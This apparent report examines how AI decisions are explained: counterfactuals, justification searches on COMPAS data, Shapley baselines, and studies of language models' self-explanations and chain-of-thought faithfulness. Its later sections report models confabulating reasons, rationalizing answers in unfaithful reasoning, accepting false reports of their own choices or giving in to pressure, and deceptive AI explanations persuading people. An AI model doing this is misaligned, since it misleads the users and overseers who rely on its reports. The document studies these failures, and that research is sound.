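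Laugel and colleagues then tried three existing methods on cases where more than a quarter of the nearby counterfactuals were unjustified. Between 63% and 100% of the counterfactuals the methods produced were justified, depending on the method and dataset. On the reoffending data, where the risk of unjustified counterfactuals was common, at least 94% were justified.

The experiments used small tables of data and mostly one type of model, a collection of 200 decision trees. Logistic regression, which FICO uses for credit scores, can't have such pockets. How much an unjustified counterfactual matters also depends on the reader. A loan applicant who meets its exact terms will get her loan, but a doctor who wants to know what distinguishes sick patients from healthy ones may learn something false about medicine, because no real patient supports the counterfactual.

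### A checkable reason for either decision

The different accounts described so far mostly come from choices within a method. A decision-maker who wants to defend a decision can also search for any true statement that supports it. Zhou and Joachims (2023), in *How to Explain and Justify Almost Any Decision*, tested how often such a search would succeed.

Zhou and Joachims used public records of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, which ProPublica journalists had collected to study COMPAS. The records include whether each person reoffended within two years. After removing unsuitable records, they had 6,172 people. They set aside 1,235 as test cases and used the other 4,937 as a reference group for checking reasons.

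Every reason had the same form: people who share certain facts with this defendant were significantly more likely, or less likely, to reoffend than the reference group as a whole. A usable reason had to meet three conditions:

- It had to be simple, mentioning at most two facts.
- A skeptic had to be able to check it against the public records. The 95% confidence intervals for the two reoffending rates could not overlap.
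- It had to fit the defendant and support the decision.

The facts could include earlier convictions, juvenile offenses and the current charge, but not age, sex or race. Zhou and Joachims had a computer try every combination. They deliberately made no correction for the number of comparisons, although some differences among so many will look significant by chance. A defendant who receives one reason cannot know how many the decision-maker tried.

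For 846 of the 1,235 defendants, or 68%, the search found a usable reason to call them high-risk and another to call them low-risk. Both reasons could be accurate. For example, a defendant might have several earlier convictions, which are associated with more reoffending, and face a charge associated with less. The other 389 defendants had usable reasons for only one decision.

Zhou and Joachims then counted how many decisions they could justify for four systems. The first used the original COMPAS predictions. The second labeled defendants high-risk or low-risk based on a ranking by race. The third used perfect information about who would reoffend, and the fourth was random.

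| Decisions | Reasons for either decision | Reasons only for the decision made | Reasons only for the opposite | Share justifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original COMPAS | 846 | 284 | 105 | 91.49% |
| Sorted by race | 846 | 243 | 146 | 88.17% |
| Perfect knowledge | 846 | 286 | 103 | 91.65% |
| Random | 846 | 182 | 207 | 83.23% |

Allowing three facts instead of two changed these shares by no more than about a quarter of a percentage point.

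Such a reason is weak evidence that the decision came from COMPAS, as the odds calculation earlier in this report shows. If a defendant initially thinks COMPAS and the random system are equally likely to have made the decision, a usable reason raises the odds that it was COMPAS to 91.49 ÷ 83.23, or about 1.10 to 1, so the probability rises from 50% to about 52%. If the alternative is the system that sorted people by race, the odds rise to about 1.04 to 1 and the probability to only about 51%.

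The defendant could learn more by looking for a reason against the decision. If there is none, the relevant counts are the 284 COMPAS decisions and 182 random decisions that had reasons only in their favor. Their ratio is about 1.56, which raises the probability that the decision came from COMPAS to about 61%. If the decision-maker can't find any usable reason for the decision, that probability falls to about 34%.

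The race-sorted system did nearly as well as COMPAS, yet none of its reasons mentioned race. Rudin describes the reverse mistake, in which an explanation attributes decisions to race when the system never uses it. Criminal history and age are correlated with race in these data, so a simple rule based on race could match most of such a system's decisions and still be wrong about their cause.

The experiment used only one dataset, and a correction for multiple comparisons would have left fewer usable reasons. Zhou and Joachims also assumed that a reason meeting their conditions would satisfy people, but didn't ask anyone. They searched for reasons without examining the inner workings of the system they were defending, so the results don't show how often LIME or Shapley values would mislead an honest user. The results apply to defendants who see only their own cases, since contradictions are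 easier to notice when people can compare decisions, as a later section describes.

### Fixed baselines and good faith

Part of this problem goes away if the bank is honest and chooses its method in advance. An honest bank wouldn't search through hundreds of true statements for one that suits it. If it also had to use the same baseline for everyone, it couldn't attribute one refusal to a car loan and an identical one to a mortgage. Sundararajan and Najmi show that Shapley values with a fixed baseline are the only attributions that meet a suitable set of requirements. These values are always zero for features that the model doesn't use.

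Someone still has to choose the baseline. Setting every feature to zero is common, but *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) points out that zero can be arbitrary. For a feature such as a person's height, it is also impossible. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) prefers the model's average output, because any single comparison case can be arbitrary too. *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs* (2020) argues that when decisions depend on a reference value of the output, such as a bank's cutoff, the baseline should be tied to that value.

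These proposals can conflict. In the two-loan example, one baseline is a person with neither loan, who scores exactly 0, the cutoff. This baseline divides the blame equally between the two loans, while the average over the 100 past applicants puts most of it on the car loan. A regulator could reasonably require either baseline, and applicants would benefit if the bank had to say which one it used.

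A fixed baseline also doesn't make the numbers easier to act on. An applicant would score 1 without her car loan, but reading that the loan lowered her score by 0.5 points might lead her to expect a score of −0.5 and another refusal. Bilodeau and colleagues prove their theorem for any fixed baseline, so agreeing on one in advance doesn't avoid the result.

A fuller explanation would help here by showing that each loan on its own adds 1 point and that having both takes away 3. Those three numbers reproduce every score the model can give. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that ordinary attributions can fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and that giving numbers to groups of features can solve this. But a model with many features has far too many groups to list, so someone again has to decide which ones the applicant sees.

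Bilodeau and colleagues recommend instead deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model many times to find out, which can take a lot of computation. In one of their examples, detecting with over 90% reliability whether a model is sensitive to small changes in ten features takes about 20,000 runs, even assuming that the model's output can't change too abruptly. But many applicants have a much narrower question. The woman with two loans wants to know whether paying one off would get her approved, and the bank can answer that by running its model twice, once without each loan. Paying off either loan would get her approved, whatever baseline the bank prefers.

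## How language models explain their own answers

Suppose the bank replaces its scoring model with a language model, which reads the whole application and writes "refuse". The applicant can now ask the model itself why it refused her. It would probably reply within seconds, in clear and polite sentences, and nobody would have to choose a baseline. But a language model has no log of its reasons to consult, so its reply may not describe what led to the refusal.

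A language model produces text one *token* at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, sets out the sequence:

1. The network processes all the text so far, which determines its internal state.
2. From that state it calculates a score for every possible next token.
3. A selection rule picks one token, either by taking the highest score or by a random draw that favors high scores.
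4. The new token joins the text, and the cycle starts again.

The applicant's "why?" is more text for the first step, and the model generates an explanation by the same procedure that generated "refuse". Its training included many explanations that people wrote, so its own explanation will usually be plausible. The explanation will be faithful only if whatever caused the refusal also shapes it, and researchers have to test whether that happens.

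Reasons that a model writes after its answer can't have caused that answer, although they may describe the cause correctly. A *chain of thought*, the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer, can affect the answer because the model processes that text when generating it.

### Reasons written after the answer

Anthropic researchers traced part of the computation inside the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59 (*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, 2025). One path through the network estimated roughly how large the sum was, another worked out that it ended in 5, and the two combined to give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got this answer, it instead described the method taught in schools, in which you add the ones and carry the 1.

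The school method gives 95, so the model's explanation is a good justification of the answer, but it doesn't match the computation the researchers found. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations people wrote, but had to find its own way of doing sums without writing anything down. The tracing method captures only a fraction of what the network does, even on short prompts, so it can't completely rule out a carrying step somewhere.

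Shkolnikov avoided this uncertainty by making sure there was nothing to report. He gave two models with publicly available weights, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, a list of ten numbered options and an instruction to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". The text up to this point was the same in every game, so each network's state was the same too, and it can't have held a secret choice of option 3 in one game and option 7 in another. Yet when Shkolnikov asked which option the model had chosen, the answers varied across the ten options.

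When the prompt stated beforehand that the secret choice was option 8, the models gave that answer a probability of about 99.9%. So they can report an existing secret choice, but they also report choices that were never made.

In another version, Shkolnikov picked an option at random, added it to the conversation, and asked the model to explain it. The explanations matched whichever option was picked. When the prompt supplied both a choice and a reason for it (that the option was even-numbered), the models gave that reason. Shkolnikov does not report how often each result occurred.

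Random draws are common in practice, and they can pick an answer that the model scored lower than another. Shkolnikov showed the same models a log of equipment events and asked yes-or-no questions about it. The selection rule left the false answer possible in 123 of 480 states for Gemma and 31 of 480 for Qwen. In those states, about one sampled answer in five was false, sometimes even though the model had scored the true answer higher.

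Suppose the bank's model gives "refuse" a probability of 60% and "approve" 40%, and the software picks one at random using those probabilities. Two applicants with identical files could then receive opposite decisions. If both ask why, one may hear about her debt and the other about her income, although their cases differed only in the random draw. The bank could ensure that identical files get the same decision by always taking the more probable answer, but the model would still write its explanation afterwards.

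A reason given after a decision can still be true. *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (Rastogi, 2026) tested this by assuming that the reasons models gave were true. The candidates were possible answers to factual questions. One question asked which of two films had the director who died later, and the model received short profiles of six films. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct chose one and wrote that it had ruled out another, *The Hole in the Wall*, because the profile didn't mention the director's death.

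Rastogi added a false sentence to that profile, stating that the film's director had died in 2010, and asked the question again in a fresh conversation. The model switched to *The Hole in the Wall*. It didn't change its choice when Rastogi instead added an irrelevant sentence of about the same length, or added either sentence to the profile of a third film that the model hadn't mentioned.

The overall results were much less clear. In one part of the largest experiment, three small models answered questions with four options. In 25 of about 380 usable comparisons, the model switched to the rejected option when given the relevant sentence but not when given the irrelevant one, and in 7 the reverse happened. With three other models the counts were 10 and 6, which could easily be chance. When the first three models had six options, the counts were 32 and 15, but this difference wasn't significant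 after correcting for multiple comparisons.

The strongest result was unrelated to the stated reason. With six options, adding the same irrelevant sentence to a profile was more likely to move the model's choice to the rejected option than to the third one, by 36 cases to 9. The rejected option is usually the runner-up, so any edit to its profile may be enough to change the choice.

A model may have given a true reason even if it doesn't switch, since an option can have more than one fault. But about 32% of the specific complaints were plainly false, because the profile already contained the supposedly missing fact. This is a serious error, like a bank refusing someone for lack of proof of income when her payslips are in the file, but the applicant can catch it.

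### Telling a model that it chose something else

In choice-blindness experiments, people often defended options they had rejected. Wu ran one such experiment with paid annotators and a version of it with fifteen language models. Each model compared two responses, picked one and gave its reasons. Wu then told the model matter-of-factly that it had picked the other response and asked it to elaborate.

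Nine of the fifteen models accepted the false report about their preference in at most 1.5% of cases, and the other six in 4.1% to 33.0%. In a pilot conversation, DeepSeek-V3 preferred response B because it tried to move on to practical steps, and dismissed response A as repetitive. When told that it had preferred A, the model praised A for staying focused and called B a confusing tangent.

The models had an advantage over the annotators because their earlier answer was still part of the text. Wu therefore repeated the experiment with first answers that gave a label but no reasons. Acceptance of the false report rose significantly in four models, and in DeepSeek-R1 it rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models still caught nearly every false report, and one did better than before. Wu concludes that some models compare the report with the reasons they wrote earlier, while others go back to the two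 responses.

But the label was still there, so DeepSeek-R1 could have caught the error from a single letter. It may have processed the contradiction and gone along with it, much as some people in the photograph experiments recognized a swap and politely explained the wrong picture. Compliance was common in another condition, where the message stated the model's choice correctly but said that the other response was much better and that the model should reconsider. Across the thirteen models with usable data, the median rate of giving in was 91.4%. The 51.7% may therefore reflect compliance as well as a failure to detect the false report.

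Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, looked for a more direct sign that a model can tell its own output from someone else's. Users of Claude models could write the beginning of the model's reply. Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, gave the model a sentence, asked for the first word that came to mind, and filled in an unrelated word, such as "bread", as the reply. Lindsey then asked the model whether it had meant to say that word or had said it by accident. Claude Opus 4.1 typically answered that it was an accident.

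This could be an inference from the text, since "bread" is an odd response to an unrelated sentence. To rule that out, Lindsey repeated the test while altering the model's *activations*, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. Adding a pattern associated with bread during the original sentence made the model more likely to accept the word as intended. Adding a pattern for another word had less effect, as did adding the bread pattern after the forced reply. The text was the same in all these cases, so the model's answer must have depended partly on its internal state before the word appeared.

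When the model accepted the word, it also invented an explanation for why bread had come to mind. The real cause was Lindsey's intervention, which the conversation did not mention. The model had some access to what it had been about to say, but no access to the reason. In one example it abandoned its explanation as too strange, and in another the explanation was plausible enough for the model to state it confidently. Lindsey calls this confabulation, although it is unclear whether a language model can be sincere. It resembles the split-brain patient's explanation of the shovel.

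### Access to internal states

In a related experiment, Lindsey told the model that someone might inject a thought into its activations, and asked whether it detected one. Claude Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the injected concept about 20% of the time under the best settings, and the publicly released models almost never reported an injected thought when there was none. Lindsey stresses that the models still usually fail, and that other details in their reports may be embellished.

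Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that even when models succeed, they may be detecting only that something about their state is unusual, not that someone changed their activations. They added trials in which only the wording of the prompt pushed the model towards a concept. Four models with public weights often classified these trials as injections, despite instructions to tell the two apart. Singh and colleagues couldn't run this test on Claude because outsiders don't have access to its activations.

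They also reexamined experiments in which models learned to predict labels calculated from their own activations. A simple classifier given only the input words predicted the labels as well as the models did. When the researchers made the labels unrelated to the meaning of the text, the models' accuracy fell almost to that of always guessing the more common label. Comparing the models with the classifier resembles the test that Nisbett and Wilson proposed for people, with the classifier in place of the outsider.

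Singh and colleagues also require that the report come from a representation of the model's own state as such. They point out that a simple alarm could print "my activations were altered" whenever some number crossed a threshold, and would do well on detection tests without monitoring itself in any deeper sense. But a simple alarm would be enough for a refused applicant if it reliably went off whenever her neighborhood had affected the decision.

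Most current models can't reliably report when something has interfered with their computation. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) tested eight models from seven developers and found that their reports of such interference were no more accurate than guesses. Simple classifiers that read the models' activations detected it with up to 95.8% accuracy, so the information was in the network but missing from the reports. The failure isn't inevitable, since a model trained specifically for the task succeeded almost perfectly.

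The most encouraging evidence about decisions comes from *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, preferences that nobody could guess. They invented 100 decision-makers, such as a Macbeth shopping for a condo, and assigned each one random weights between −100 and +100 for five features, so Macbeth might strongly prefer low ceilings. The models trained on 50 choices by each character but never saw the weights.

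The researchers then used the models' new choices to work out how much weight the models actually gave each feature. They also asked the models for these weights directly, in separate conversations where the models couldn't see their choices. The correlation between reported and actual weights was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini, where 1 would be a perfect match. Without the training on choices, the correlations were only 0.10 and −0.01, so guessing the weights by common sense can't explain the result.

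Plunkett and colleagues next trained the models on correct reports for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. They also rose for 100 new characters whose preferences the models had to supply themselves, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. The best result for people, from Adam Morris's experiments, is about 0.80.

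These are substantial correlations, but 0.54 leaves about 70% of the variation in the actual weights unexplained. The result for new characters is also harder to interpret, because a model's ordinary preferences probably follow common sense, and training may have made it better at expressing a common-sense guess. Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models introspect. When the models learned to choose as Macbeth would, they may also have learned to describe his tastes without introspecting.

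An accurate report is useful to someone who only wants a true answer, however the model produces it. But these reports describe how a model weighs features over a whole class of choices, like the list of weights in the bank's old scoring formula. An applicant would still have to combine the weights with her own details, and the reports could miss anything unusual about her case.

Developers also can't assume that a model that makes good decisions can describe how it makes them. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) found that during training, faithful self-reports lagged far behind good decisions and then appeared abruptly.

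### Reasoning written before the answer

A chain of thought is more likely to be the real reason for an answer, because it can be part of the computation. Suppose a model multiplies 17 by 24 by writing that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, then adding them to get 408. It can use both intermediate results when it writes the final number, because they are already in the text. A network does only a limited amount of computation for each token, so writing down results lets it solve problems it couldn't solve in one go.

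But the model's answer doesn't have to depend on the steps it writes. It may already favor an answer before the first step and then write steps that lead there. When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude for a calculation that involved the square root of 0.64, its chain of thought matched its internal steps. When they asked for the cosine of a large number, which Claude couldn't easily work out, it sometimes wrote that it had done a calculation, but they found no trace of one. When the prompt included a hint about the answer, Claude sometimes worked backwards from the hint to find steps that would produce that answer.

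Miles Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that the wording of a prompt could push a model towards a particular answer without the model's explanation revealing the influence. Researchers later planted hints in multiple-choice questions and checked whether the chain of thought mentioned a hint that had affected the answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites one such test with six kinds of hint, in which as few as 25% of chains were faithful for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

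Planted hints are artificial, so Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for the same problem in ordinary questions. They wrote 4,834 pairs of questions that compared two things in opposite orders, such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?". They filtered out ambiguous pairs, so that one question in each pair should get a yes and the other a no. A model that gives both questions the same answer must be wrong once.

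In one pair of questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash was first asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It correctly answered no, reasoning that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern. Asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it again answered no, writing that the two are on different continents, so "south of" has no practical meaning here.

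Either answer might seem reasonable on its own, but together they show that the model left out the hemispheres exactly when they would have led to a yes. The model answered no repeatedly, in 198 of 200 attempts at the first question and 126 of 200 at the second.

One contradiction could still be an accident, so Arcuschin and colleagues collected ten responses to every question and counted a pair as unfaithful only if it met three conditions:

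- The share of correct answers differed by at least 50 percentage points between the two questions.
- Over all questions of the same type, such as which of two books is shorter, the model's answers leaned towards yes or no by at least 5 percentage points.
- The question with more wrong answers was the one whose correct answer went against that lean.

The river and salt flat easily meet the first condition. The model was right 99% of the time on one question and at most 37% of the time on the other. These are some of the results for whole models:

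| Model | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without thinking | 1.84% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with thinking | 0.04% |

"Thinking" here means the model writes a long chain of thought before it responds to the user. The 0.04% is two pairs, with thinking limited to 1,024 tokens. A limit of 64,000 tokens produced slightly more unfaithful pairs. The model had often declined to answer for lack of information under the lower limit, but with more tokens it sometimes continued until it had made up a reason for yes or no.

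Arcuschin and colleagues interpret most of this as rationalization, in which the model leans towards yes or no first and then produces an argument for that answer. They also consider the possibility that the wording of a question instead affects which facts the model recalls, and that the model then reasons from those facts in the way it states. If one version of a question leads the model to recall the wrong release date for a film, the chain of thought is mistaken but still describes how the model reached its answer.

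To separate the two accounts, they looked at what changed between the two answers in each unfaithful pair. In the median model, 18% of these pairs used the same facts but a different style of argument, as with the river and the salt flat. Differences in recall can't explain those pairs. In another 52%, only the facts changed, so differences in recall could still explain them.

Arcuschin and colleagues doubt it, partly because the models tended to cite the correct value for one question and a wrong one for its reverse. This is weak evidence, since a pair counts as unfaithful only if the model does much worse on one of its questions. Their better evidence is that they could partly predict the lean from the network's internal state before the reasoning began. They acknowledge that they haven't established which came first.

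The lowest rates are also uncertain. Arcuschin and colleagues estimate that about 2% of the pairs are still ambiguous despite their filters, which is more than the total share of unfaithful pairs for the best models. But a low rate doesn't mean that a model's reasoning is nearly always faithful, because the test can only detect a hidden influence that makes the model contradict itself. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best on reversed questions, yet it often failed to mention the hints in the earlier test.

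The same researchers also looked for illogical steps in solutions that reached the right answer. They gave six models 215 problems from the Putnam, a difficult mathematics competition for university students. One problem asked for which whole numbers n the equation 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has positive whole-number solutions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, run without extended thinking, tried a single example for n = 2, which failed. It then cited a "careful examination of the constraints" and concluded that only n = 1 works.

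This conclusion is correct, but the examination doesn't appear in the reasoning. In a separate conversation, the same model labeled the step invalid. For all three developers in the test, models with thinking took fewer such shortcuts than their counterparts without it.

### Whether the written steps matter

These models date from 2024 and 2025, and their developers have since released much stronger ones. No one seems to have rerun the reversed questions on models from 2026. The newer measurements mostly test whether the answer depends on the written steps at all.

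*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested sixteen models by checking whether each step in a chain of thought was necessary for the answer. For most general-purpose models, the steps were largely unnecessary. In DeepSeek-R1 models, 91% to 93% of steps were necessary for mathematics problems, but only 36% to 40% for judging whether a text expressed positive or negative feelings. OpenAI's o4-mini depended on 74% to 88% of its steps in five of six tasks, but on only 24% in the sixth, medical questions.

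The difference between mathematics and sentiment makes sense if models use written steps when a task requires them. Most people can tell at a glance whether a film review is favorable, and a network can probably do so without writing anything first. A long calculation is different because later steps depend on earlier results. On this view, a chain of thought is most informative when the model couldn't solve the problem without it.

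A model's written reasoning isn't a complete record of how it reached its answer. According to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026), models sometimes write a wrong step, correct the error internally and reach the right answer without mentioning the correction. This often happens in mathematics problems with several steps, where the model can fall back on memorized knowledge. The text can also leave out an influence even when the written steps are necessary to reach the answer. For example, a model may work through a calculation without mentioning that it chose the calculation because of a hint.

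It is also unclear whether further training will make written reasoning more faithful. In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, the models whose steps mattered most had learned to reason through reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well. But *RFEval* (2026) compared versions of the same models after different kinds of training and found that reinforcement learning can reduce faithfulness. The two papers used different measures, so both results may be right. *RFEval* also found that accurate answers do not guarantee faithful reasoning.

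Training models to mention what influenced their answers looks more promising. Arcuschin and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Turpin and colleagues in which this training cut undetected unfaithfulness from 88% to 6%. The training needs examples in which the developer already knows what influenced the answer, and a bank often won't know what influenced its own refusals.

Deciding on a loan application is probably more like judging a film review than solving an equation. A model can do it in one step, so the reasoning it writes may have little to do with its decision. Arcuschin and colleagues recommend using chains of thought to identify unreliable answers, and advise against using them to certify good ones. If an applicant's neighborhood appears in the reasoning, the bank has something to investigate, but her neighborhood may have affected the decision even if only her debt appears there.

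## How to test whether an explanation is true

Applicants can't see how a bank's model reached its decision, so if the bank asks them whether its explanations are clear and convincing, their answers will depend on how the explanations sound. Researchers often evaluate explanations in much the same way. To test how reliable such answers are, experimenters have given people explanations that contain no information or have nothing to do with the model.

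### Explanations with nothing behind them

In an experiment published in 1978, Ellen Langer and colleagues had a researcher ask to go ahead of people at a library photocopier. When the researcher had only five pages to copy, 60% agreed without being given a reason, and 94% agreed when the researcher claimed to be in a rush. When the reason was "because I have to make copies", which is true of anyone who wants to use a photocopier, 93% agreed.

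*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) tried this with a mock-up of a meal-recommendation app. Thirty people, in three groups of ten, planned a day's food for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight. One group saw no explanations. Another saw *placebic* explanations, which look like explanations but add no information (for example, "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm"). The last group saw real explanations that mentioned calories, nutritional values and the system's certainty.

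Participants rated their trust in the algorithm and its recommendations on a scale from 1 to 5. The median was 3 without explanations, 4 with placebic ones and 5 with real ones. The median ratings for whether the explanations had made the algorithm more understandable were 1, 4 and 5, respectively. Nobody in the group without explanations chose the salad that the app recommended for lunch, while four people in each of the other groups did.

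These groups are too small to show much. The placebo also had some content, because it included the claim that the recommended meal would give the best result. The four people in that group who chose the salad said they wanted the best result for the mother, so the claim may have persuaded them.

Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, ran a larger experiment in which 189 people worked out the best age for someone to start claiming US Social Security. They did ten practice problems and saw the correct age after each answer. A third of the participants also read a useful explanation, for example that a person with a long lifespan should claim later to get higher monthly payments. Another third read that claiming at 70 "produces the most benefits in the long run", which only repeats that 70 is the correct answer.

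Shymanski and colleagues gave people a test without explanations. Those who had previously read useful explanations were off by 2.52 years on average, compared with 3.05 years for those who had read placebic explanations and 2.87 years for those who had read none. The difference between the useful and placebic groups was statistically significant, yet both were equally satisfied with the software that had explained the answers. On two other ratings, including how much the explanations had helped, the researchers could show neither that these two groups differed nor that they were equal.

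An explanation can also be detailed but have no connection to the decision. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023), in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, asked 80 people whether old Eurovision songs had finished first or last, then showed them the predictions of a supposed AI that was right half the time. For each song, ChatGPT had written one explanation for a win and one for a loss, each based on a randomly chosen line of the lyrics. Half the participants saw the explanation that matched the AI's prediction.

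People who saw these explanations didn't follow the AI more than people who didn't see them. Both groups switched to its answer in about 8% of the cases where it disagreed with them. People who saw explanations reported slightly more trust (−0.22 compared with −0.55, on a scale from −2 to 2), but only 31 people answered those questions and the difference could be chance. Nobody pointed out that some explanations included praise for the singer's delivery, although the AI supposedly knew only the artist, country and lyrics.

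People may say they trust a system without relying on it, as *Not All Trust is the Same* (2026) concludes. It recommends measuring trust and reliance separately. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), systems that gave invented reasons for false claims convinced people more than honest systems did, and could strengthen belief in misinformation.

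### Following good and bad advice alike

Perhaps a better test is whether people make better decisions with an explanation than without one. Many studies had found that they do, but *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu et al., 2020) pointed out that in nearly all of them the AI was much better at the task than the people. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51.1% of the time, the AI 87.0%, and people with the AI's help 74.6%. In a task like this, anything that makes people follow the AI more often will raise their score, regardless of the explanation's content.

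Bansal and colleagues chose tasks in which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers and books were favorable, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. People working with the AI were more accurate than either people or the AI alone, but explanations did not help significantly more than showing the AI's confidence. The explanations tended to raise people's accuracy when the AI was right and lower it when the AI was wrong.

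Explanations also affect how accurate people think a system is. *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) reports an image-classification experiment in which participants underestimated the system's accuracy when its explanations made less sense to them, regardless of how accurate it had been while they used it.

A university thesis, *Assessing the trustworthiness and acceptability of explanations for machine learning*, found that people trusted explanations of hate-speech classifications almost as much when the classification was wrong as when it was right. It also reports that people couldn't reliably tell faithful explanations from unfaithful ones. But it defined faithfulness by the words human annotators had marked as reasons, which is closer to plausibility, so the second result is weak evidence about whether people can recognize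 the real reasons for a model's decision.

Yang, Folke and Shafto, in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, offer an account of what readers are doing. People expect a machine to reason as they would, and they interpret its explanation by comparing it with the one they would have given. Participants in their experiment saw a photograph and guessed which of two labels, such as "toaster" or "quill", a computer would give it. Some also saw a heat map of the parts that had mattered to the computer. The theory predicts their guesses like this:

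P(label after seeing the map) is proportional to P(label before) × exp(−λ × (1 − similarity))

Similarity, which runs from 0 to 1, measures how closely the map matches the area the reader would have marked for a label. The number λ sets how heavily a mismatch counts against that label. Suppose a reader is 80% sure that the computer will say "toaster" and gives "quill" the other 20%. The map's similarity is 0.3 for "toaster" and 0.9 for "quill". If λ is 3, her confidence in "quill" rises from 20% to about 60%.

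When a person judges which label a saliency map supports, her answer depends on what she thinks identifies the object. If the model recognizes quills by the desk they usually lie on, a faithful map will highlight the desk, and she may take it as evidence for some other label.

### The case against plausibility, and its limit

Despite these problems, researchers often use plausibility to evaluate explanation methods. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (2023) cites a review of papers that introduced new methods between 2014 and 2020. Of the 181 papers that included a quantitative evaluation, 68 measured plausibility, making it the most common of the review's twelve criteria. A common way to measure it is to have people outline the important part of a picture, then calculate how much of the outlined area a heat map covers.

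The paper objects that people and machines decide differently, so a human outline doesn't establish what the machine used. If a network recognizes wolves by the snow behind them, a faithful heat map should highlight the snow. That map would score badly for plausibility, while a false map that highlighted the wolf would score well.

Choosing explanation methods for their plausibility also means that more wrong decisions come with convincing explanations. In an experiment by Himabindu Lakkaraju and Osbert Bastani, misleading explanations increased 47 law students' trust in an unfair model for bail decisions.

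This is a good argument against treating plausibility as evidence of truth, but faithfulness alone isn't enough. A printout of a model's million weights would be perfectly faithful, but it wouldn't help an applicant understand the decision. The paper accepts that explanations must be understandable, but argues that they can be without matching what people expect.

Readers' expectations also have a legitimate use in spotting a model's errors. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, prove that without assumptions about what readers already know, an explanation can help them understand what a model will do but not see when it is wrong. This makes sense because the explanation comes from the model, while whether the model is right depends on the world. Someone who reads that a classifier relied on the word "Posting" to identify a message about atheism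 can object only because she knows the word has nothing to do with atheism.

Her objection is useful only if the classifier relied on that word. So someone must first establish that the explanation is faithful to the classifier, without asking readers how it sounds.

### Scrambling the model

One check is to damage the model and see whether the explanation changes. Adebayo and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced the weights of trained image-recognition networks with random numbers, starting with the layer nearest the output and working backwards. At each stage they produced new heat maps for the same pictures. Randomizing the weights destroys what the network learned, so an explanation of that learning should change a great deal.

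Some methods passed, including one that measures how sensitive the output is to each pixel. But the maps from guided backpropagation barely changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomized the higher layers. They noted that some of these maps looked like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces the outlines in a picture without a trained network. A person would probably find such a map convincing, since outlines tend to follow the object.

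A bank could run the same check on written reasons. If a clerk's template still produces "your debt is too high" after someone scrambles the scoring model, the sentence can't depend on what the model learned. The bank should compare only cases where the scrambled model still refuses the applicant. Otherwise a language model given only the file and the decision would pass the check, because it would write a different reason whenever the decision changed.

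Failing this test is fairly strong evidence against a method. Passing it shows only that the explanation depends on the weights in some way, and a program that turned the weights into random patterns would pass easily. A good method can also fail. For example, if the picture contains one object on a blank background, even a scrambled network can respond only to the object, so similar maps for the trained and scrambled networks may both be right.

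### Deleting the features an explanation names

If an explanation names the features that caused a decision, removing those features should change the decision. In the original scoring example, the bank would still refuse the applicant without the debt item, so the explanation "your debt is too high" fails this test. Without the −1.9 for recently opened accounts, her total would rise from −0.4 to +1.5 and the bank would approve her. One can also keep only the named features and check whether the decision stays the same.

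Removing a feature and rerunning the model directly tests whether that feature caused the decision, and anyone who can run the model can do it. The test works best when the decision has a single decisive cause. Suppose a bank refuses anyone with a recent bankruptcy and anyone without an income, and an applicant has both problems. Removing either one leaves the refusal in place, so the test would wrongly indicate that neither mattered. Removing both together would show that they did, but a model with 20 features has 190 pairs to try, plus all the larger groups.

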